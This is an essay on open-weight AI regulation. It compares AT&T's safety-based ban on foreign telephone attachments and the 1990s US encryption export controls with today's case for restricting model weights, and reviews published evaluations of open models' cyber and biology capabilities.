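For more than half a century, AT&T used a safety argument to keep other companies' equipment off its telephone lines. Before 1956, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, had a monopoly on American long-distance calls and on local service in areas with over 80% of the country's telephones. Regulators accepted that monopoly. As the appeals judge Oakes recounted in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), AT&T preserved a second monopoly, over telephones and office switchboards, by cutting off customers who attached anything it had not supplied.

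The ban dated from 1911 and was part of AT&T's tariff, the document in which a telephone company files its prices and conditions with the regulator. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the directory in a phone booth. The justification was that telephones send electrical signals into a shared network, so a bad telephone could spoil other people's calls or injure the company's workers.

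### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, but AT&T told shops and customers that its tariff forbade the device. The maker complained in 1948 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, and waited seven years for a decision. The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. It still ruled for AT&T, because the cup could make a caller's voice up to 13 decibels fainter and somewhat distorted.

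An appeals court overturned that decision. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that the muffling affected only the two people talking. Customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The procedure also seemed unfair to Bazelon, because AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission.

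AT&T then rewrote the tariff to allow harmless devices, but not if they made an electrical connection to its equipment or linked its lines to another system. That excluded the Carterfone, a cradle that let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. An operator laid the handset in the cradle, which passed the conversation between the two systems without wires. Thomas Carter's company made about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

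An FCC hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless and said AT&T had to allow it, but considered the general ban on such devices in AT&T's tariff reasonable. In June 1968 the FCC struck down the ban. Writing for the commission in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) said the tariff was unlawful because it excluded harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T had argued that it had to control every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It also predicted that other manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Johnson replied that AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed, and that manufacturers would have to keep up.

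AT&T may not have known that the Carterfone was harmless. Johnson considered this irrelevant, since the company had barred the device without regard to its effects. The Carterfone had also been on the market for seven years, and it is slightly odd that a company worried about harm had not found out in that time whether the device caused any.

### The rented box

The FCC left AT&T to write the replacement rule. Under the new tariff, customers could connect other companies' equipment electrically, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained for a fee. Dialling and the other signals that control the network also had to come from AT&T's equipment. Ordinary telephones send those signals, so customers still could not replace AT&T's telephone with one bought elsewhere.

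In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the tariff take effect in January 1969 but said this was not approval. Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to an electricity company that insists on supplying every toaster its customers plug in.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AT&T rents out a switchboard for $50 a month, a rival charges $40, and the box costs another $20. The rival's customer pays $60, so most customers stay with AT&T. AT&T benefits even if it makes no profit on the box. This is a simple case of raising rivals' costs, because the tariff required no box for AT&T's own switchboards.

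In a later government antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, manufacturers also gave evidence that the boxes were over-engineered, often late or unavailable, and sometimes incompatible with their products, according to Greene's 1981 opinion. The requirement to use them also led customers to fear that other companies' equipment was unsafe.

The tariff had exceptions under which railways, pipeline and power companies, NASA, the armed forces, and customers in remote or hazardous places could use their own signalling equipment under limited conditions. Some of these users probably had better engineers than an ordinary office. But a remote location doesn't make a device safer for the network, so the exception for remote customers is hard to explain by safety alone.

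### What the Academy found

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on technical questions, to review the dispute. The Academy appointed a panel of 15, including executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories as well as people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac, a railway and MIT. The panel took AT&T's warnings seriously in its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970). The chapter on *Transmission and Protection Considerations* explains what could go wrong.

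The most serious danger was to telephone workers, who spliced cables with bare hands because the wires were too thin and the terminals too close together for gloves. One cable could hold 2,700 pairs of wires. A badly made or badly installed device could put 110 volts from a wall socket onto a line. That voltage could kill someone, and it usually would not trigger the protective devices already on telephone lines. But the Academy also called this perhaps the easiest danger to guard against, because the voltage could enter only where the customer's device met the line.

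Excessive signal power was a danger to other people's calls. A single long-distance radio link could carry up to 1,800 calls, and too strong a signal on one could cause noise on the others, let callers hear each other's conversations or even overload the whole link. Exceeding the power limit did not benefit people who were talking, but it gave customers sending computer data fewer errors while putting other calls at risk. As more computers used the network, AT&T could not simply rely on customers to keep to the limit voluntarily.

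The limit on signal power came from a short calculation. Engineers measure such power in dBm, where 0 dBm is one milliwatt and every 10 dBm less is a tenth of the power. Long-distance equipment gave the clearest calls when each channel averaged −16 dBm. Below that level, random background noise drowned out more of the signal, and above it the amplifiers added distortion that grew faster than the signal did. Not every channel is busy at once, and people usually take turns to speak, so each user could safely have 3 dB more. The signal also lost about 1 dB between the local exchange and the point where engineers defined the limit. At the exchange, the limit was therefore

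−16 + 3 + 1 = −12 dBm

or about 0.06 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds. Any competent engineer could check a device against that figure.

Other faults could interfere with the control of calls or with privacy. The long-distance network used a 2,600-hertz signalling tone, so a device that produced too much energy near that pitch could cause a wrong bill or cut off a call. The two wires in each pair also had to be electrically balanced. Grounding one wire made interference between neighbouring lines 20 decibels worse, and grounding one wire in each of two pairs could make it 60 decibels worse. Such a fault was hard to find because the customer who caused it might notice nothing wrong.

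The Academy concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. It also concluded that engineers could describe the harms, and the ways to prevent them, explicitly enough for people of normal technical competence to act on. It identified two methods that could protect the network, alone or in combination. One was the protective equipment that AT&T's tariff required, and the other was a properly authorised programme of technical standards, with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The Academy found no technical reason why either would significantly restrict innovation, and said that choosing between them raised economic and social questions outside its study.

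AT&T later told a court that the report had, on balance, found the company's boxes appropriate, but the Academy's covering letter does not rank the boxes against a standard. After 1970, the dangers were still a good reason to limit what customers could attach, but no longer a sufficient reason to prefer AT&T's box to a standard.

### Registration in place of the box

The FCC opened a formal inquiry in 1972 and adopted a registration programme in 1975. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met published technical specifications. Customers could plug in any telephone of a registered model without a box, while unregistered equipment still needed one. The programme also covered AT&T's own equipment, although the FCC exempted almost everything already in use. If the programme had applied only to other manufacturers, testing costs would have been another burden on AT&T's rivals.

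The rules also define harm. The current version in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, lists electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, malfunctions of their billing equipment, and worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call. AT&T's complaint about the Hush-A-Phone would fail under this definition because the cup affected only the two people talking.

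Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court, and much of their case was about money. States kept home telephone service cheap by letting companies overcharge for business equipment, so competition in that equipment might raise household bills. In the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), two of the three judges upheld the programme. They noted that, by the companies' own account, charges for the boxes only covered their costs, so the companies would not directly lose revenue if the boxes were abolished. The third judge, Widener, thought the FCC should have studied the economic effects first. State regulators had estimated that open connection would cost consumers $360–740 million a year by 1980, and the Bell System put its own registration costs at $94 million in the first year.

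Cheap home service is a respectable reason to protect a monopoly, but it is unrelated to dangerous voltages. An official who accepted AT&T's safety argument in order to protect the subsidy would have been acting for the public but defending the ban with the wrong argument.

Many companies entered the market after the original ban ended. *Northeastern Telephone Co*, another antitrust decision, mentions giants such as ITT as well as very small firms. By 1975 the FCC had found that various customers had long used rival equipment without a box and that nobody had demonstrated any harm to the network. There is indirect evidence that the standards worked in later years. The Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) announced that the FCC would stop approving equipment itself. Manufacturers could use a certification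 body or declare that their products met the standards. The FCC probably would not have done this if registered telephones had been causing serious trouble, although the network's technology had also changed considerably by then.

Some kind of check was still necessary. In 1974 the FCC took up a dispute over a Phonemate answering machine that ran on four batteries. The commission assumed that four batteries could not hurt the network. But Phonemate had designed the machine badly, and it could harm the network in some circumstances, according to History of Computer Communications.

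### What AT&T wanted

Litton, which had tried to sell office telephone systems, sued AT&T and won. The jury found that AT&T had opposed technical standards in bad faith in order to exclude competitors. Damages in such cases are tripled, and the trial judge put the final judgment at about $277 million (Conner 1985). On appeal, AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on actual harm from other companies' equipment.

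AT&T had an explanation for choosing the box. Its own review group thought in 1968 that standards were technically feasible, but feared that AT&T would face antitrust suits if it wrote and enforced rules for its competitors. The group also thought that good equipment could be as dangerous as bad equipment if installed badly. The Academy's report gives some support to that point, since it recommended that certification cover installation and maintenance too.

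This explains the choice in 1968 better than it explains what AT&T did later, when the FCC was considering standards that a public agency would enforce. According to Greene, the government's evidence tended to show that AT&T had concluded by about 1973 that some kind of certification was feasible, but opposed it to protect its revenues and market position. When the FCC began its inquiry in 1972, AT&T withheld its support to "buy time" to prepare for competition. Greene's judgment was provisional, because AT&T had not yet presented its defence. In a later suit by General Dynamics, another federal judge, Nordberg, let AT&T contest the findings in Litton again.

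This dispute separates a real danger from an incumbent's interest more clearly than most. AT&T ran the network and held most of the evidence about it, and some of the dangers the company described could have killed people. An outside body then confirmed the dangers and identified another way to prevent them, and a published standard open to any manufacturer replaced AT&T's control. The FCC could adopt that standard without deciding AT&T's motives, because it protected the network and made any rents AT&T wanted much harder to collect.

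AT&T's response to the proposal for enforced standards is also better evidence of its motives than the original ban. In 1911, a cautious engineer and a monopolist might both have banned unfamiliar devices. By the early 1970s, outside reviewers had concluded that enforced standards would work, so the engineer would have had much less reason to keep resisting them. Similarly, if a closed lab opposed a narrower rule that independent experts considered equally safe, that would reveal more about its motives than its support for a broad restriction on open weights.

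### Why a model is not a telephone

AT&T could stop interference by disconnecting the customer whose telephone caused it. Disconnection could not bring back an electrocuted worker, but the accident would expose the fault before it killed many more people. Nobody can disconnect a published model, and someone who runs one at home has no connection to a shared network where a company or regulator could install an equivalent of the protective box.

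The Carterfone decision put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to exclude a device. The California Supreme Court read it as requiring a company to show that harm was actual or at least probable, not just possible. That rule is sensible when a harmful device usually causes only crackling on the line until someone unplugs it, but it is much harder to defend for an AI model that has a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

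A clean record is also less reassuring for models than for telephone devices. If 3,500 similar devices have worked without harm, the chance that the next one is harmful is probably below 0.1%. But ten harmless releases of very capable open models would not rule out even a 20% chance of disaster per release. At that risk, ten releases in a row would still pass without a disaster about 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

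The telephone standard worked because engineers knew which quantities to measure and how much of each the network could take. Developers have no comparable figure for how much a model can safely help with a biological weapon, and current proposals for independent model testing depend on finding a usable substitute. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model after it passes a test, whereas a registered telephone normally stays as its manufacturer built it.

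## Encryption export controls that industry opposed

AT&T and the brand-name drug companies raised safety objections to products that competed with their own. In the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s, the leading software companies instead opposed export controls that intelligence and police agencies defended on security grounds. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. The United States treated software that did this well as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad.

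### Forty bits

Americans could make, buy and use encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department controlled exports of strong encryption because it was on the department's Munitions List. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, the department could take as long as it liked over a licence and refuse it on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision. By contrast, for products on the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, officials had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent elsewhere.

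In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an exception. A mass-market program would move to the Commerce list automatically if its keys were no longer than 40 bits and it used RC2 or RC4, two encryption methods owned by RSA Data Security. The separate public keys that computers use to agree on a message key could have up to 512 bits, because they must be much longer to be equally secure. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength. The committee found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

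A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one with a single $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Testing all of them would have taken

2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds

or 15 days, and the student found the right one in eight. Each additional bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted for unclassified data in the 1970s, uses 56-bit keys. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to test all of those.

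Intelligence agencies intercepted foreign communications, and police tapped telephones with a court's permission. Both feared that encryption would end this access. Encryption built into ordinary products would protect a company's trade secrets, but it would also protect terrorists planning a bombing. According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since every exporter had to explain its product to officials. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose much of their access in the long run. They wanted a delay of some years, so the argument that encryption would eventually spread anyway did not address their concern.

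### Who gained and who lost

American software companies had commercial reasons to object, since about half their industry's sales were abroad. Writing a second version of a program with longer keys was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions was not, so many companies sold the weaker one everywhere. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys in shops, but most downloaded the internet version because it was more convenient. That version had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too, so the export rule also made Americans less secure.

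The companies would have lost these sales whether or not the controls protected national security, so their opposition is weak evidence that the controls were unsound.

Some of the clearest commercial winners from the export controls were foreign. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, quote a government advisory committee on the German company Brokat, which had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat won half of the European market for internet banking software after offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. The controls were obviously not intended to help foreign companies.

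RSA Data Security also benefited from the rule, because companies needed its permission to use RC2 and RC4, while DES was free. It still campaigned against the government's encryption policy, which suggests that profiting from one detail of a rule does not always lead a company to support the rest.

### PGP, Clipper and the sellers of spare keys

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had violated the export controls, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the version of a program that people can read, as a book. The government did not stop exports of printed code, so someone abroad could buy the book and scan or type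 in the code.

The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls using 80-bit keys. Under a system called key escrow, two government agencies would each keep half of a spare key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. Clipper was voluntary. The administration hoped that government purchases and easier export would make it a standard, but few people bought the products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow feature while keeping the encryption.

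According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the administration moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. As an incentive to software companies, it allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan to develop and sell products with a way of recovering keys.

Some companies stood to profit from key escrow, though most were much smaller than the software companies that opposed it. Mykotronx, a small Californian company, supplied the Clipper chips, and VLSI Technology manufactured them. Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, sold key-recovery software that other companies would need if export licences required key recovery. But it also compiled the list of foreign encryption products that critics cited most often against the controls. The prospect of profit is not enough to show that these companies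 brought about the policy, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed Clipper's encryption method itself.

The agencies are a more plausible source of the policy. They would not earn economic rents, but they stood to keep an important power and avoid more expensive ways of gathering the same information. The NSA also helped decide which products companies could export, and it held much of the secret evidence about how encryption would harm the country, much as AT&T had held most of the evidence about harm to its network. An official can sincerely want to catch terrorists and still give too little weight to an American shopper whose browser has weak keys. A rule's supporters can therefore have a stake in it even when no powerful company is behind it.

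### The panel with security clearances

Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent study. The council's committee had 16 members with backgrounds in law, intelligence, computing and other fields, and 13 of them had clearance to see classified material. The council reported that these 13 had concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material, because it mattered to specific operations but not to the general argument. This made it much harder for officials to tell critics that they would agree if they knew what the agencies knew.

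The committee found some truth on both sides. Export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American products dominated the market and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. But major powers made their own encryption, which the controls couldn't affect. Low use abroad was also poor evidence that the controls worked, since few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them.

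The committee recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. It said that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export if their makers gave the government full technical details, and that no law should restrict encryption inside the United States. It also opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but supported pilot projects, Tech Monitor reported.

One argument for relaxing the controls was that it might help the intelligence agencies. Foreign customers who rejected 40-bit American products might buy foreign ones with keys longer than 56 bits, made by companies that did not have to explain their products to the NSA. A ban on American open-weight models could do similar harm if it moved users to Chinese models that American officials know less about.

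The committee thought DES would be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but said officials should raise the limit as computers improved. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Even a careful panel can choose a technical threshold that soon becomes outdated, so the committee was right to recommend a way of changing it.

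### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls argued that restricting American exports was pointless if foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, a test known as foreign availability. Trusted Information Systems began counting foreign products in 1993 and by December 1997 had found 656 from 29 countries. Hoffman and colleagues raised the total to 805 products from 35 countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used methods stronger than DES.

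Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. Two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These interests matter less than they would for a forecast, because the survey named products that a sceptic could look up.

The count was harder to interpret. The National Research Council noted that Trusted Information Systems had a brochure for every product on its list at the time but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Even the brochures revealed serious flaws. One British product accepted a single-character key, which an attacker could guess almost immediately. The council's committee had no reason to think specialised American security products were better on average. But foreign products mattered only if people would use them, and most people used whatever encryption came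 with their word processor or browser. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

Suppose an intelligence agency listens to 1,000 targets. 100 belong to governments that make their own encryption, 200 would find a foreign product, and 700 use only what is built into ordinary American software. Export controls can't stop the first 300 from encrypting, but they preserve access to the other 700, even with 805 foreign products on sale. The agency would lose that access once a foreign company built strong encryption into software that ordinary people want.

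The number of encryption products can fall while availability improves. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States. Of these, 546 were foreign, well below the 805 counted in a 1999 survey, and very few of the earlier products were still on the list. But encryption had become much easier to get, because nearly all software could now be downloaded. Both surveys were incomplete, so their counts are minimums.

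Schneier and colleagues were arguing against a newer proposal to make companies build in a way for police to read encrypted data. They expected capable criminals to switch to a foreign product and careless ones to make other mistakes that would get them caught. This argument is stronger against a rule aimed at a few determined people than against the original export controls, which could succeed by keeping the average user unprotected. Restrictions on open-weight models are mostly meant to stop a few dangerous people, who would have good reason to look for a foreign model. A single foreign model that is good enough could matter more than hundreds of mediocre ones, so the number of available models is less important than how far they lag behind the best closed ones.

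### Source code as speech

The export controls also faced challenges under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 two of the three Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

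One of the two, Judge Bright, had doubts. Bright wrote that source code lets programmers communicate with each other but also controls computers, and that it does not have the same protection when it does the latter. Bright also suggested that the Supreme Court might need to review the case. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* reproduces this short opinion.

On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Because the court withdrew the 1999 decision, people who cite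 it are wrong to say it settled that code is speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable but narrower ruling. He wanted to use a website to publish encryption programs from a computer law course. A trial judge ruled that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in an opinion by Chief Judge Martin, holding that the First Amendment does protect source code. The court did not strike down the controls, but returned the case to the trial court because the rules had changed in the meantime. First Amendment protection does not make every restriction unlawful, since courts can still weigh speech against national security.

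It is uncertain how far this reasoning would protect model weights. Bright relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from each other. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, although researchers study them with software and publish what they find. A developer would probably have a stronger claim to protection for a paper explaining how to build a model than for the model's weights.

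### The rules of 2000

The Clinton administration announced a new policy in September 1999, effective 14 January 2000, that let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls as the review before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

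The rules were looser for published source code. Anyone could post it for free download without waiting for a review, as long as they sent the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The government had stopped requiring permission for the kind of release it could least control, and required only notice. Officials at least knew what was in circulation, and volunteers without a legal department could comply by sending an email.

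The relaxation had several possible causes. Bernstein had won in court twice, though the second ruling was no longer in force. A Senate committee had approved a bill on encryption exports in 1999, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that it went no further. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 survey arguably contributed, but several of the survey's researchers worked at that university. Companies had also lobbied for years. However, a National Research Council committee had recommended relaxation in 1996 for public reasons that did not depend on the companies' interests, so their lobbying is not a good reason to call the new rules regulatory capture.

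### Weak keys that outlived the controls

To comply with the old rules, programmers had built weak encryption options into the software that secures web connections. Many servers still supported these options in 2015, though modern browsers no longer requested them. That year, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues reported an attack called FREAK, which exploited these options, in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request weak, export-grade encryption. The website sent back a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it, although they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could work out the matching secret key within hours and then impersonate the website, often for days, because servers tended to reuse the key.

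More than a quarter of the web servers that offered encrypted connections still supported these weak keys. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post about the discovery, lists the NSA and White House websites and the FBI's page for crime tips among the vulnerable sites.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a related flaw, Logjam, the same year. It affected another way of agreeing on keys, in which many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on one such number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. The flaw affected 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Unlike FREAK, it came from the design of the standard, so a browser that followed the standard was still vulnerable.

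The export controls weren't the only cause, since programmers had 15 years to remove the old options and one of the attacks also needed a bug. But without the controls, there would have been no reason to create the options. Nobody assessing the policy in 1996 could have accounted for this harm, which affected people using modern encryption long after the restriction had ended.

### Why weights are not encryption software

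Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a crime but doesn't carry one out, and the police can still use informants, searches and other evidence. Wide use of encryption also prevents many crimes, such as theft of card numbers, so the committee could conclude that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to AI models. A capable model might help someone attack a power station or make a pathogen, and in some fields models may help attackers more than defenders.

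One programmer could write PGP using mathematics found in libraries around the world. The National Research Council observed that people could carry such knowledge across a border in their heads. Nobody can carry a leading AI model that way, and training one costs far more than most companies or universities can afford. Foreign supply therefore depends on a few developers, which could stop publishing their weights or fall behind. This makes a count of foreign models in one year a less reliable guide to the next year's supply than the encryption surveys were.

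Governments can also control AI chips. Encryption software ran on any ordinary computer, while training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The committee thought governments could control encryption hardware roughly as they did conventional weapons, but that software was much harder to control because anyone could copy it perfectly at almost no cost. By that reasoning, limits on chip exports can slow the training of new foreign models, but not the spread of finished ones, which take much less computing power to run than to train.

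Export controls are easier to enforce on closed models because the owner can refuse foreign customers. The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models depended on that ability. With an open-weight model, as with PGP, a government has to act before the first download.

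## How strong the safety case against open weights is

An AI model that can explain how to pick locks adds little danger if the public library has a good book on the subject. The relevant danger is therefore a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. Restricting the model cannot prevent harm that people could do just as easily without it.

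A safety case for restricting open weights needs three things to be true. Some model must have a dangerous capability, releasing its weights must increase harm, and the rule must prevent enough of that increase to be worth its costs. Let N be the number of people who attempt a certain kind of attack each year and L the harm from one success. If the chance of success is p₀ without the open model and p₁ with it, the marginal harm per year is

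N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

In an invented example, 200 people a year try to cause serious harm, and each success does $10 billion of damage. Each person's chance of success is 0.1% without the open-weight model and 0.3% with it, so the model adds an expected $4 billion of harm a year. A rule that kept the model from a quarter of these people would prevent $1 billion of that harm. If they could all download an equally good model from abroad, the rule would prevent none of it, however dangerous the model was.

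### What has changed since 2024

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024. They found that most research on misuse had not compared what people could do with the models to what they could already do without them, for instance by searching the web. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

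Open models have since become far more capable, and government institutes now test the leading ones. The comparison that Kapoor and colleagues wanted is still uncommon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

The strength of the safety case also depends on the baseline. If evaluators compare each release only with the previous open model, and each adds 10% to the yearly harm, every release looks minor. But eight such releases more than double the harm, since 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights. The framework calls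 the risks of openness irreversible and says that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This is stronger evidence coming from Z.ai than it would be from a closed lab, because it goes against Z.ai's own interest.

A closed model of equal ability is also an imperfect baseline, because its owner can still supervise it. An open model that only matches its ability may therefore add risk.

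### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cybersecurity lag in October at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. That figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

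Other measurements differ somewhat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for models released in the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), implies that the model lags by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall and CAISI a shorter one, so it is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general.

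The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the answers by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a widely used index therefore calls for some caution. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

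The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed lab discovers that its newest model is good at hacking banks, the banks have perhaps three to seven months before criminals can download a similar model. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

### Attacks on computers

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had begun selling access to it but before the scheduled release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two experiments. In one, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, which was running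 arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other experiment, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

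A private evaluation supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges, but that Kimi K3 had no verified solution to a harder set.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro got less far than a closed model released seven months earlier, and repeated attempts will not help much if it always fails at the same step. But AISI did little to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it may have somewhat underestimated them.

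The most worrying result involves real software, the Firefox browser. The fix for a Firefox security flaw can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed a single click from the victim.

Open models have dangerous capabilities in computer security. Releasing them probably increases harm, because criminals can use them without supervision. Nobody has measured by how much, since these experiments test what models can do, not how many more attacks succeed.

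### A biology trial with 153 novices

There is less evidence on biology, and it is harder to interpret. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways of testing for misuse: automated questions, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials with human participants. Only the trials directly measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

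*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests, so the results are a fairly good guide to how much an equally capable open model would have helped.

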